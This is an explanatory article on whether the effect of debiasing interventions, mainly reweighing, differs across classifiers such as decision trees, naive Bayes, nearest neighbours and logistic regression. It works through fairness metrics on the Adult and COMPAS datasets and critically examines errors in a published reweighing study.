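# Whether the effect of a debiasing intervention depends on the choice of classifier

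## Debiasing interventions, classifiers and fairness metrics

A classifier is a program that puts each case into one of a few categories, usually two, after training on cases whose categories are already known. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants, and courts, hospitals and employers use them for similar decisions. If the training data contain a difference between groups, such as men and women, the classifier's decisions tend to repeat that difference and sometimes enlarge it. A debiasing intervention changes the data, the training or the outputs to try to reduce the difference. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Hort, Chen and colleagues, 2022) collects 341 publications on such methods.

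Researchers often describe an intervention as "model-agnostic", meaning that it works with any classifier. The term doesn't imply that the intervention reduces the gap between groups by the same amount in a decision tree as in a logistic regression, and studies have found different results on whether it does.

Two datasets recur in this work. Adult, also known as Census Income, contains US census records for 48,842 people, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS, named after a risk-scoring program that US courts use, covers defendants' criminal histories and demographics, and the task is to predict who reoffends within two years. The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race, and a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Adult's overall base rate is 24 percent. Figures in *Revisiting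 Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) imply base rates of about 11 percent for women and 30 percent for men.

### How seven classifiers reach a prediction

Every classifier here takes as input a row of features, such as age, years of schooling and hours worked. Most estimate the probability of the positive label as a score between 0 and 1. A cut-off, 0.5 by default, turns the score into a decision.

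**Logistic regression** multiplies each feature by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Training finds the coefficients that make the known labels most probable. These coefficients are the same for everybody, so if an extra year of schooling adds 0.3 to the weighted sum of features for a cleaner, it also adds 0.3 for a surgeon.

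A **decision tree** is a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a person is over 35, that ends in a leaf. The training algorithm tries every feature and threshold, keeps the split that makes the two resulting groups purest, and repeats the search within each group until it meets a stopping rule. A common measure of impurity is the Gini index, which for two classes is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positives. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 when all examples belong to one class. A new person's score is the share of positive training examples in the leaf where that person lands. Small changes in the data can produce a completely different tree, according to *Decision Trees*, a page in the user guide for the Python library scikit-learn.

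**K-nearest neighbours** stores the training data instead of building a general model. To classify a new person, it finds the $k$ most similar people in that data and takes a majority vote of their labels, as scikit-learn's *Nearest Neighbors* explains. If $k = 5$ and three of the neighbours are positive, the score is 0.6 and the prediction is positive.

**Naive Bayes** estimates the overall shares of positives and negatives, and how common each feature value is within each class. To classify a new person, it multiplies each class's overall share by the frequencies of that person's feature values within the class, and predicts the class with the larger product. The method is called "naive" because this multiplication treats the features as independent within each class, which they seldom are.

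A **random forest** averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of the people and with only a random subset of the features available. This makes it more stable than a single tree. **Gradient boosting** also combines trees but grows them one after another, fitting each new small tree to the errors left by the sum of the earlier ones. It is an excellent choice for tabular data such as Adult, according to scikit-learn's *Ensembles*.

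A small **neural network** passes the features through one or two layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. The last unit turns its sum into a probability as logistic regression does, so without the middle layers the network is a logistic regression. Training adjusts all the weights in many small steps to reduce the error.

### Measuring the gap between groups

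Suppose a classifier classifies 100 loan applicants, 40 from an unprivileged group and 60 from a privileged one. Approval is the positive prediction, and "would repay" is the positive true label.

| | Unprivileged (40) | Privileged (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay, approved (true positives) | 5 | 32 |
| Would repay, refused (false negatives) | 5 | 8 |
| Would default, approved (false positives) | 3 | 4 |
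| Would default, refused (true negatives) | 27 | 16 |
| Approval rate | 8/40 = 0.20 | 36/60 = 0.60 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 5/10 = 0.50 | 32/40 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 3/30 = 0.10 | 4/20 = 0.20 |

*AI Fairness 360* (Bellamy, Dey and colleagues, 2018) introduced an open-source toolkit whose definitions later benchmarks have adopted. Four of its metrics compare the two columns of the table. In the formulas, $u$ is the unprivileged group, $p$ is the privileged group and $\hat{Y}=1$ is a positive prediction.

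| Metric | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity difference (SPD) | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid u) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p)$ | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
| Disparate impact ratio (DI) | $P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid u) \,/\, P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p)$ | 0.20 / 0.60 = 0.33 |
| Equal opportunity difference (EOD) | $TPR_u - TPR_p$ | 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 |
| Average odds difference (AOD) | $\tfrac{1}{2}[(TPR_u - TPR_p) + (FPR_u - FPR_p)]$ | ½(−0.30 − 0.10) = −0.20 |

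Parity means 1 for DI and 0 for the other three, for which negative values favour the privileged group. The metrics measure different things. In this example, 25 percent of the unprivileged applicants and 67 percent of the privileged ones would repay, so a classifier that judged all 100 people correctly would have an EOD and an AOD of 0 but an SPD of −0.42. How much an intervention helps therefore depends on the metric, so any claim about it must include the metric. AOD can also be 0 when both TPR and FPR differ between the groups, because a TPR difference of −0.2 and an FPR difference of +0.2 cancel out. AIF360 therefore offers a second version that averages the absolute differences.

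Balanced accuracy measures how well the classifier predicts over all applicants, regardless of group. It is the average of the true positive rate and the true negative rate, here ½(37/50 + 43/50) = 0.80. It is useful alongside the fairness metrics because a classifier can score perfectly on those and still predict badly. A classifier that refuses every applicant has an SPD, an EOD and an AOD of 0, but its balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

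The Theil index is the odd one out. Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, borrowed it from economics, where it measures inequality of income, and replaced income with a "benefit" $b_i = \hat{y}_i - y_i + 1$. A false positive gets 2, a correct prediction 1 and a false negative 0. With $\mu$ as the mean benefit over $n$ people, the index is

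$$T = \frac{1}{n\mu}\sum_{i} b_i \ln(b_i/\mu)$$

where a benefit of 0 contributes nothing to the sum. The loan example has 7 false positives, 80 correct predictions and 13 false negatives, so $\mu$ is 0.94 and $T$ comes to 0.165. A value of 0 means that everyone receives the same benefit.

That formula does not include group membership. Speicher and colleagues show how to split the index into a between-group part and a within-group part. In the loan example, the mean benefits of the two groups are 0.95 and 0.93, so the between-group part is about 0.00004. Almost all of the 0.165 is inequality within groups, even though the approval rates are 40 points apart. A fall in the Theil index after an intervention may therefore mean only that the classifier makes fewer mistakes. Speicher and colleagues also found that methods that remove unfairness between groups can raise the within-group part, and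 with it the total index.

Signs and labels need checking before numbers are compared across papers. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, subtract in the opposite direction, so a positive value means discrimination against the unprivileged group. COMPAS is more confusing, because the natural "positive" is a prediction that someone will reoffend, whereas Bellamy and colleagues treat *not* reoffending as the positive label, with women as the privileged sex and white defendants as the privileged race. Reversing the labels changes the sign of SPD and AOD but not their size. EOD, however, becomes the old difference in false positive rates with its sign changed. In the loan table, it would go from −0.30 to +0.10 for the same decisions.

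### Before, during and after training

A debiasing intervention can change the training data (123 of the publications that Hort and colleagues gathered), change the training itself (212) or work on the trained model (56). Some publications use more than one of these approaches and are counted more than once.

Reweighing acts before training by giving some training examples more influence than others. The prejudice remover, from Kamishima and colleagues, acts during training. It adds a penalty to the prediction error that training minimises, and this penalty grows as the predictions depend more on the protected attribute. Reject option classification acts after training and does not change the model. For people whose scores are close to the cut-off, say between 0.4 and 0.6, it gives the favourable decision to those from the unprivileged group and the unfavourable one to those from the privileged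 group.

The choice of intervention often depends on which parts of the system a developer can change. Someone who buys a finished model from a vendor can use only post-processing. For classifier dependence, the important difference is whether the intervention comes before, during or after the classifier's training. After reweighing, a learning algorithm still has to train a model on the altered data. A penalty has to fit into a particular training procedure, and a rule about scores near the cut-off affects more people when the model produces many such scores.

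### Reweighing

Reweighing comes from Kamiran and Calders, and it is the intervention that researchers have most often tried across different classifiers. Some papers call it reweighting. The aim is a training set in which the protected attribute $s$ and the label $y$ are statistically independent, without altering anyone's label. Each example gets the sample weight

$$w(s,y) = \frac{P(s)\,P(y)}{P(s,y)}$$

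The numerator is the share of people who would have that combination of group and label if the two were independent, and the denominator is the share who actually have it. A combination gets a weight above 1 if it is rarer than it would be under independence, and below 1 if it is more common.

Suppose the same 100 loan applicants are now training data, with their true labels. Forty are unprivileged, and 50 of the 100 would repay. If group and repayment were independent, 0.4 × 0.5 = 20 percent of the applicants would be both unprivileged and able to repay, but only 10 of the 100 are.

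| Group and label | People | Expected if independent | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprivileged, would repay | 10 | 20 | 2.00 |
| Unprivileged, would default | 30 | 20 | 0.67 |
| Privileged, would repay | 40 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Privileged, would default | 20 | 30 | 1.50 |

The weights still add up to 100 people, but both groups now have a base rate of 50 percent. When few people share a combination of group and outcome, each of them can get a large weight. In Kamiran and Calders' example, employers accepted four of five male job applicants and two of five female applicants. The one rejected man gets a weight of 2, so anything unusual about him counts double.

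Reweighing always balances the training data. When Oldfield and colleagues applied it, the SPD of the labels went from −0.195 to 0 in Adult and from −0.135 to 0 in COMPAS. Those figures describe the data before any classifier is trained. Of a classifier trained on the balanced data, Kamiran and Calders say only that it is "likely that its predictions will be (more) discrimination-free as well". In AIF360, reweighing leaves the features unchanged and returns new weights, so its effect depends entirely on how the learning algorithm uses those weights.

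### Starting gap, effect and final gap

Take a fairness metric $M$, a classifier $c$ and one division of the data into training and test sets. Train $c$ without the intervention and compute $M$ on the test set, then do the same with the intervention. The intervention effect is

$$E_c = M_c^{\text{after}} - M_c^{\text{before}}$$

and it is always a change within one classifier. Classifier dependence is a difference between two such changes, $E_a - E_b$, that is larger than chance variation explains. Whether classifier $a$ is fairer than classifier $b$ is a separate matter, and papers that report only effects, or only final values, make the two easy to confuse. Two invented classifiers show how far apart they can be:

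| | SPD before (starting gap) | SPD after (final gap) | Effect | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | −0.30 | −0.15 | +0.15 | 50% |
| Classifier B | −0.10 | −0.02 | +0.08 | 80% |

Measured in points, the intervention has almost twice the effect in A. But anyone who wants equal approval rates should prefer B, whose final gap is 2 points against A's 15. B was also the fairer of the two on this metric before the intervention. Its starting gap was only 10 points, so it could not have matched A's effect without overshooting. As a share of the starting gap, the effect is larger in B. Both measures are valid, but a paper has to say which one it uses. Overshooting can also produce a large effect without reducing the gap. A classifier that goes from −0.05 to +0.05 has an effect of +0.10, but its gap is the same size as before, in the opposite direction.

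An intervention's effect on a fairness gap also doesn't show which group's results changed. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated a health problem that was more common in a minority group. Reweighing narrowed the gap between the two groups' rates of missed cases, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority group.

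Comparisons also need to control the classification cut-off. Oldfield and colleagues varied it from 0.01 to 0.99 for a logistic regression on the original Adult data, and EOD and AOD fluctuated considerably, most of all in the middle of the range. If the cut-off differs between the models before and after debiasing, part of the measured effect may come from that difference. Bellamy and colleagues addressed this by always choosing the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy on separate validation data.

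A difference between two effects could also be due to chance. Bellamy and colleagues repeated each of their experiments on 25 random divisions of the data, and the fairness metrics varied far more between divisions than accuracy did, especially on German Credit, a dataset of only 1,000 loan applicants. If a test set has 300 people, a third of them unprivileged, and approval rates are near 70 percent, a rough calculation puts the standard error of SPD from sampling alone at about 0.06. An effect is usually less noisy than that, since it compares two models on the same people. Still, a difference of 0.07 between two effects, like the one between A and B, would mean little on a test set of that size without many repetitions.

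## The study that reported the largest differences between classifiers

Blow, Qian and colleagues (2024), at Prairie View A&M University in Texas, reported the largest differences between classifiers. In *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360*, they applied reweighing to five classifiers and concluded that its effectiveness is "model-specific". According to their abstract, the decision tree reaches 100 percent balanced accuracy and its bias falls to 0 on three metrics, while nearest neighbours hardly benefits. The study's tables give strong reasons to doubt both findings, which, if right, would make the choice of classifier one of the most important decisions for someone using reweighing. The results for the other three classifiers are more believable.

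The experiment had four settings: Adult and COMPAS, each with race and then sex as the protected attribute. In each setting Blow and colleagues trained a decision tree, a naive Bayes classifier, k-nearest neighbours, a logistic regression and a random forest. They then computed weights with AIF360, trained all five again and compared balanced accuracy and five fairness metrics. These are their results for Adult by sex, before and after reweighing:

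| Classifier | Balanced accuracy | SPD | DI | AOD | EOD | Theil index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.743 → 1.0 | −0.361 → −0.191 | 0.279 → 0.374 | −0.320 → 0.0 | −0.378 → 0.0 | 0.113 → 0.0 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.742 → 0.721 | −0.335 → −0.086 | 0.337 → 0.800 | −0.281 → 0.007 | −0.318 → 0.020 | 0.111 → 0.119 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.739 → 0.739 | −0.398 → −0.398 | 0.162 → 0.162 | −0.408 → −0.408 | −0.531 → −0.531 | 0.121 → 0.121 |
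| Logistic regression | 0.744 → 0.713 | −0.358 → −0.071 | 0.279 → 0.779 | −0.318 → 0.019 | −0.377 → 0.029 | 0.113 → 0.140 |
| Random forest | 0.747 → 0.727 | −0.378 → −0.139 | 0.288 → 0.722 | −0.329 → −0.064 | −0.376 → −0.077 | 0.107 → 0.107 |

The tree has the same four perfect values (a balanced accuracy of 1.0, and 0 for AOD, EOD and the Theil index) in the other three settings.

### A decision tree that makes no mistakes

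A balanced accuracy of 1.0 means that the tree classified every person correctly. Any classifier that does so scores 0 on EOD, AOD and the Theil index, so the three zeros are not separate findings about fairness. With no errors, the true positive rate is 1 and the false positive rate is 0 in both groups, which makes EOD and AOD 0, as for the error-free classifier in the loan example. The Theil index is 0 because everyone's benefit is 1, the mean benefit is 1 and $\ln 1 = 0$.

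SPD and DI behave differently. Perfect predictions are identical to the true labels, so SPD equals the gap between the groups' base rates and DI equals their ratio. This makes it possible to check what the tree's "predictions" were. Together, SPD and DI determine the positive rates of both groups:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p) = \frac{SPD}{DI - 1}, \qquad P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid u) = DI \times P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid p)$$

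For Adult by sex, the privileged group's rate is −0.1910 / (0.3740 − 1) = 0.305. The same calculation for all four settings gives:

| Setting | SPD after | DI after | Positive rate, unprivileged | Positive rate, privileged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.1910 | 0.3740 | 11.4% | 30.5% |
| Adult, race | −0.1066 | 0.5863 | 15.1% | 25.8% |
| COMPAS, sex | −0.1383 | 0.7732 | 47.1% | 61.0% |
| COMPAS, race | −0.1769 | 0.7060 | 42.5% | 60.2% |

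After reweighing, the tree's rates by sex are almost the same as the base rates that Oldfield and colleagues' figures imply for Adult, 11.0 percent for women and 30.5 percent for men. Before reweighing, it gave positive predictions to 13.9 percent of women and 50.0 percent of men, far above the base rate for men. By race, the gap in Adult's raw labels is about 10 or 11 points depending on the split, which is also consistent with the tree's results. COMPAS is a much smaller dataset, so its test sets vary more. Oldfield and colleagues report an SPD of −0.135 and a DI of 0.788 for its raw labels, close to the tree's values by sex.

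The tree's perfect predictions after reweighing are implausible, because sample weights add no information about the people in the test set. On Adult by sex, the other four classifiers had balanced accuracies between 0.71 and 0.74 after reweighing, and the tree was in the same range before reweighing. On COMPAS, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years, none of the other classifiers exceeded 0.68.

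More likely, the evaluation scored the true labels instead of the tree's predictions, or scored data that the tree had memorised. AIF360's source code shows one way the first error could have happened. A dataset in AIF360 has a field for labels and a field for scores, and if the user supplies no scores, the program fills the score field with a copy of the true labels. To evaluate a classifier, a researcher normally copies the test set, replaces the scores with the classifier's own and applies the cut-off. If the code for the tree left out the replacement step, applying the cut-off would have reproduced the true labels.

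Memorisation is the other possible explanation. A tree without a stopping rule can keep splitting until it reproduces its training labels, so it could get a perfect score if it was tested on its own training data. A random forest tested that way would usually score close to perfect too, but the forest's balanced accuracy on Adult was only 0.727 by sex and 0.745 by race, so the mistake of testing on training data would have to affect only the tree.

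The base rates make a third possibility unlikely, which is that the code compared the tree's predictions with themselves. Balanced accuracy would also be 1.0 in that case, but SPD would be the gap in the predictions, which need not match the gap in the labels. Neither the paper nor its preprint establishes what did happen, so the tree's results after reweighing can't count as evidence for or against reweighing.

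### The code and the cut-off

Blow and colleagues don't explain how they chose the cut-off, but there is a strong clue in *AI Fairness*, a public collection of tutorials by Alameer (2023). It includes a notebook that demonstrates reweighing with AIF360 and a logistic regression. For COMPAS, the notebook reports balanced accuracy, DI and AOD before and after reweighing, by race and by sex. All twelve results match Blow and colleagues' logistic regression to the fourth decimal. Because the split is random, this match would be very unlikely unless both used the same code with the same random seed. The Adult results are close but not identical, with a balanced accuracy before reweighing of 0.7417 in one and 0.7437 in the other.

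The notebook trains on 70 percent of the data and divides the rest equally between validation and testing. It tries 100 cut-offs from 0.01 to 0.99 on the validation data and keeps the one that gives the *unweighted* model the highest balanced accuracy. That cut-off is 0.27 for Adult and 0.51 for COMPAS. The notebook then applies the same cut-off to the model trained with weights. Blow and colleagues' tables are consistent with this procedure. Before reweighing, their logistic regression gave positive predictions to 49.7 percent of the men in Adult, although only about 30 percent of those men have positive labels, so the cut-off was probably well below 0.5.

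Keeping one cut-off avoids comparing two models at different cut-offs. But reweighing shifts the scores by an amount that can depend on the classifier, so a cut-off that suited the first model may give the second many more or many fewer positive predictions overall.

The notebook also standardises the test features inconsistently. Before reweighing, it correctly uses the averages and spreads of the training data, but after reweighing it uses those of the test data. The two models therefore receive slightly different versions of the same people's data, so part of any measured effect may come from this difference rather than from the weights.

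### Why nearest neighbours did not improve

On the Adult dataset, every nearest-neighbour result is identical to four decimal places before and after reweighing, for both race and sex. The simplest explanation is that the algorithm never used the weights, since common implementations of nearest neighbours don't accept them. If so, the classifier was trained on the same data both times, and the identical results are not evidence that it is unaffected by debiasing.

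On COMPAS, however, the results changed, which ignoring the weights would not by itself explain. Balanced accuracy fell from 0.641 to 0.631, SPD by race went from −0.214 to −0.343, and SPD by sex went from −0.234 to −0.255. All five fairness metrics got worse for both attributes. Blow and colleagues write in one place that nearest neighbours became more biased on COMPAS, which agrees with their tables, but they also write that its fairness marginally improved and, in their summary, that it worked well there.

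Those tables suggest that the weights did not cause the change. After reweighing, nearest neighbours has a balanced accuracy of 0.6311 and a Theil index of 0.1762 on COMPAS by race, and the same two values by sex. Neither metric uses group membership, so they depend only on the predictions. Weights that balance race differ from weights that balance sex, so they should lead to different predictions. They did for the logistic regression, which has a balanced accuracy of 0.634 by race and 0.656 by sex. Nearest neighbours almost certainly made the same predictions both times, so whatever changed them was unrelated to the protected attribute.

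The different standardisation of the test data would be consistent with these results. Nearest neighbours classifies by distance, and rescaling the test features changes distances. The effect would also be larger on COMPAS than on Adult, whose test set would be about nine times as large, because the averages of a small test set tend to differ more from those of the training data. This is a conjecture, since it assumes that Blow and colleagues used the notebook's procedure for all five classifiers.

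If it is right, nearest neighbours was an accidental placebo. Its SPD on COMPAS by race changed by 0.13 even though it did not use the weights, which gives a rough idea of how much SPD can change in that setting for other reasons.

### Errors that the journal version corrected

In the preprint that Blow and colleagues posted in 2023, nearest neighbours and logistic regression have the same balanced accuracy, SPD, AOD, DI and EOD on Adult by race, both before and after reweighing. Two such different algorithms are unlikely to agree on five metrics to four decimals, so one row is probably a copy of the other. The identical values affected the conclusions, because the preprint lists logistic regression among the classifiers that resist debiasing. The journal version gives logistic regression its own row, in which SPD goes from −0.2435 to −0.0523, one of the larger improvements in that setting.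 But the text still describes logistic regression's bias as apparently unchanged.

The preprint also has five negative values for the Theil index, all for nearest neighbours, but the index can't be negative. It is the average of $x_i \ln x_i$, where $x_i = b_i/\mu$, and the average of the $x_i$ is 1. Because $x \ln x$ is convex, its average can't be lower than its value at $x = 1$, which is 0. One of the negative values, −0.1416, is the same as the EOD in the neighbouring column, so it looks like a copying error. In the journal version all the values are positive.

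Another mistake remains in both versions. Blow and colleagues define SPD by the usual formula but write that a negative value benefits the unprivileged group. The numbers in the tables follow the formula, so only the explanation is backwards.

### The three remaining classifiers

The results of the three classifiers other than the tree and nearest neighbours look like those of models that used the weights. The table gives their SPD before and after reweighing, with the intervention effect in brackets.

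| Setting | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | −0.358 → −0.071 (+0.29) | −0.335 → −0.086 (+0.25) | −0.378 → −0.139 (+0.24) |
| Adult, race | −0.244 → −0.052 (+0.19) | −0.295 → −0.115 (+0.18) | −0.201 → −0.107 (+0.09) |
| COMPAS, sex | −0.272 → −0.119 (+0.15) | −0.413 → −0.200 (+0.21) | −0.376 → −0.162 (+0.21) |
| COMPAS, race | −0.249 → +0.055 (+0.30) | −0.248 → −0.178 (+0.07) | −0.154 → +0.146 (+0.30) |

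On the Adult dataset, reweighing substantially reduced the gap between men and women for all three classifiers, and the effects were within 0.05 of each other.

The gap closed in different ways, however. Calculating the positive rates from SPD and DI, as for the tree, shows how each group fared:

| Adult, sex | Women, before → after | Men, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 13.9% → 24.8% | 49.7% → 31.8% |
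| Naive Bayes | 17.0% → 34.4% | 50.6% → 43.0% |
| Random forest | 15.3% → 36.0% | 53.1% → 49.9% |

In the random forest, most of the change came from more positive predictions for women. In the logistic regression, more of it came from fewer positive predictions for men, and the overall positive rate fell. The effects on SPD are similar, but a bank that used the logistic regression to approve loans would approve fewer after reweighing. Some of the difference between the models may come from the fixed cut-off, and choosing a new cut-off for each reweighed model could bring the three closer together.

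The COMPAS results by race are the study's strongest evidence that the effect depends on the classifier. Logistic regression and naive Bayes started with nearly the same gap, so the difference between their effects, 0.30 against 0.07, can't be explained by one having had more room to improve. If the test set was 15 percent of the 5,278 people in Oldfield and colleagues' version of COMPAS, it had about 790 people, and the standard error of a single SPD would be roughly 0.04. A difference of 0.23 is too large to come from the sampling of test cases alone.

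Even so, this single result appears to come from one split. Blow and colleagues don't report averages over repeated splits or any measure of spread, whereas Bellamy and colleagues had used 25 splits for this kind of comparison. The change of 0.13 for nearest neighbours is another reason for caution. On COMPAS, with sex as the protected attribute, the effect was as large for naive Bayes as for the random forest, so naive Bayes does not respond weakly in general.

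Not all of the large effects on COMPAS by race were improvements. The random forest's statistical parity difference (SPD) went from 15 points in favour of white defendants to 15 points against them, and its average odds difference (AOD) moved further from 0, from −0.106 to +0.195. The effect on naive Bayes was less than a quarter as large, but its final SPD was only slightly larger in size than the forest's, and its final AOD, −0.132, was closer to 0.

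### The follow-up study

The same five researchers repeated their main result later in 2024. *Data Augmentation via Diffusion Model to Enhance AI Fairness* (Blow, Qian and colleagues, 2024) tested whether adding synthetic training data to the Adult dataset improves fairness. The researchers generated 20,000, 100,000 or 150,000 synthetic records with a diffusion model, which learns to produce realistic data by removing noise step by step. They then trained the same five classifiers with and without reweighing.

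The tree again has a balanced accuracy of 1.0 and zeros for AOD, EOD and the Theil index in all eight reweighed settings. Blow and colleagues present this as successful mitigation without expressing doubt. The implied positive rates are 10.4 to 11.4 percent for women and 30.5 to 30.9 percent for men, so they still match the raw labels regardless of how much synthetic data was used in training. The US National Science Foundation's public record of *Comprehensive Validation on Reweighting Samples for Bias Mitigation via AIF360* also reproduces the original abstract unchanged, including the tree's perfect result.

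Nearest neighbours shows the same pattern as before. Its results after reweighing change slightly with 20,000 and 100,000 synthetic people and hardly at all with 150,000, but balanced accuracy and the Theil index are always the same for race and for sex.

The follow-up also has copying errors. With 20,000 synthetic people, the tree's results before reweighing are identical for race and sex on every metric. The stated sizes of the training, validation and test sets add up to 50,842, 2,000 more people than Adult contains. One reweighed logistic regression has a reported SPD of −0.0100 and a DI of 0.8020, which together would mean that only 5 percent of men received a positive prediction. An SPD of −0.1000 would give a more plausible 51 percent, so the reported SPD probably has a misplaced digit.

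The new runs are still useful because they show that, for sex, the differences between the other three classifiers do not persist when the training data change. On the original data, the effect on SPD was largest for the logistic regression and smallest for the random forest. With 100,000 synthetic people the order reverses, and the effect is 0.34 for the random forest, 0.31 for naive Bayes and 0.29 for the logistic regression.

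By race, the order is steadier. Naive Bayes has a larger effect than the random forest every time:

| Synthetic people added | Logistic regression, SPD by race | Naive Bayes, SPD by race | Random forest, SPD by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.244 → −0.052 | −0.295 → −0.115 | −0.201 → −0.107 |
| 20,000 | −0.216 → −0.045 | −0.311 → −0.098 | −0.141 → −0.095 |
| 100,000 | −0.232 → −0.104 | −0.398 → −0.113 | −0.170 → −0.109 |
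| 150,000 | −0.218 → −0.013 | −0.415 → −0.091 | −0.186 → −0.090 |

With 150,000 synthetic people, the effect of reweighing is 0.32 in naive Bayes and 0.10 in the random forest. The effect is about three times as large in naive Bayes because that classifier started further from parity. After reweighing, the two classifiers' gaps differ by less than 0.01 in every row, so someone choosing between the reweighed models would have no reason to prefer either on this metric.

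## Which classifiers can take in weights, resampled data or changed labels

Reweighing can only work if the learning algorithm uses the weights. Data-preparation steps in scikit-learn normally return only the transformed data, but AIF360's scikit-learn version of reweighing also returns the weights, and its documentation warns that this breaks scikit-learn's conventions. A user who passes on the data without the weights trains the original classifier again.

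### How each algorithm uses a weight

For logistic regression, training means minimising a loss, and each sample weight $w_i$ multiplies one example's contribution to it:

$$L = -\sum_i w_i\,[\,y_i \ln p_i + (1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the true label, 1 or 0, and $p_i$ is the predicted probability. An example with a weight of 2 counts as much as two identical examples. A neural network trained on the same loss uses weights in the same way. Oldfield and colleagues describe reweighing in general as a change to the loss, a description that fits some classifiers better than others.

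A decision tree can use weights in place of counts, so that the share of positives in a group is their total weight divided by the total weight of the group. The algorithm chooses splits with the Gini index, which is computed from this share, and each leaf's score is the share in that leaf. Suppose a leaf contains five unprivileged applicants from the loan example, two who would repay and three who would default. Without weights, its score is 2/5 = 0.4, so the tree rejects everyone in the leaf. With a weight of 2 for each applicant who would repay and 0.67 for each who would default, the score is 4/6 = 0.67, and the tree approves them all. The weights may also change which splits the algorithm chooses, so this leaf might not exist. Random forests and gradient boosting can use weights in each of their trees.

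Naive Bayes estimates frequencies by counting people, or by adding up their weights when the data is weighted. In the loan data, 20 percent of those who would repay are unprivileged, against 60 percent of those who would default. After reweighing, both figures are 40 percent. If group membership is one of the features, it then multiplies the scores of both classes by the same number and no longer affects the prediction. Other features that correlate with the group still affect it. Kamiran and Calders wrote that the weights work directly in "any method based on frequency counts", which covers naive Bayes and trees.

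### Weighted votes among nearest neighbours

K-nearest neighbours doesn't minimise a loss or estimate frequencies in training. In scikit-learn's *KNeighborsClassifier*, the training method takes features and labels but no sample weights. The class's "weights" option can make closer neighbours count for more, but it is unrelated to sample weights. Users can supply their own function for this option, but the function receives only the distances, so it can't look up a neighbour's sample weight. The class accepts sample weights only in the method that computes accuracy.

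AutoGluon, a library that trains many kinds of model automatically, accepts the weights and then ignores them when it trains its nearest-neighbour model. Its source code logs a message about this, but at a lower priority than Python's ordinary information messages, so many users will probably never see it. Anyone who compares classifiers with AutoGluon will find that reweighing has no effect on nearest neighbours, as in Blow and colleagues' results on Adult.

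This is a limit of the software, since a weighted vote is easy to define. If $N_k$ is the set of the $k$ nearest neighbours, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i \in N_k} w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i \in N_k} w_i}$$

In scikit-learn, a programmer can build this by getting the indices of the nearest neighbours in the training data and then looking up their weights.

Kamiran and Calders' ten job applicants can serve as an example again. Suppose the only feature is a test score (the scores are invented) and the classifier has to judge a new applicant who scored 50.

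| Training example | Test score | Distance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, rejected | 52 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Woman, accepted | 47 | 3 | 1.50 |
| Woman, rejected | 46 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Man, accepted | 55 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Woman, rejected | 44 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Man, rejected | 57 | 7 | 2.00 |
| Woman, accepted | 58 | 8 | 1.50 |
| Man, accepted | 62 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Man, accepted | 66 | 16 | 0.75 |
| Man, accepted | 70 | 20 | 0.75 |

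With $k = 1$, the only neighbour is the rejected woman who scored 52, so the prediction is rejection. Weights can't change that, because a single neighbour always has the whole vote. With $k = 5$, two of the five neighbours were accepted, so the score is 0.4 and the prediction is rejection. Reweighing doesn't change this if the software ignores the weights. In a weighted vote, the two accepted neighbours have a total weight of 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 and the three rejected ones have 2.0. The score rises to 2.25/4.25 = 0.53, and the prediction changes to acceptance.

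Even when a nearest-neighbour classifier uses the weights, they can change a prediction only where the neighbours' labels are mixed. If all five neighbours have the same label, the prediction stays the same whatever the weights are.

### Resampling in place of weights

Kamiran and Calders proposed resampling for learning algorithms that can't use weights. The method divides the training data into four groups by protected attribute and label, then draws a number of examples from each group equal to the group's size multiplied by its weight. From the ten applicants, it draws three accepted women, two rejected women, three accepted men and two rejected men, so both sexes have a base rate of 60 percent.

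Uniform sampling draws examples at random within each group. Preferential sampling instead copies and removes the examples closest to the decision boundary, on the theory that discrimination is most likely to have affected borderline cases. Finding these examples requires a ranking model, a classifier that scores every training example.

For logistic regression, resampling is a noisy version of weighting, since a second copy of an example adds the same amount to the loss as a weight of 2. For nearest neighbours, resampling differs from weighting because copies take up places among the $k$ neighbours and push other examples out. Suppose the resampling makes as few changes as possible to the ten applicants. It copies one accepted woman and the rejected man, and removes one rejected woman and one accepted man. There are 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 ways to do this. The 5-neighbour classifier accepts the new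 applicant in 9 of them, whereas the weighted vote always accepted them. The 1-neighbour classifier, which weights could not affect, accepts the new applicant in the 8 cases where the resampling removes the rejected woman who scored 52.

### Massaging the labels

Massaging, Kamiran and Calders' other substitute, changes labels instead of the number of examples. It turns some negative labels in the unprivileged group into positive ones, and the same number of positive labels in the privileged group into negative ones. With $n_u$ unprivileged and $n_p$ privileged people among $n$, the number of changes needed in each group is

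$$M = \text{gap in base rates} \times \frac{n_u\,n_p}{n}$$

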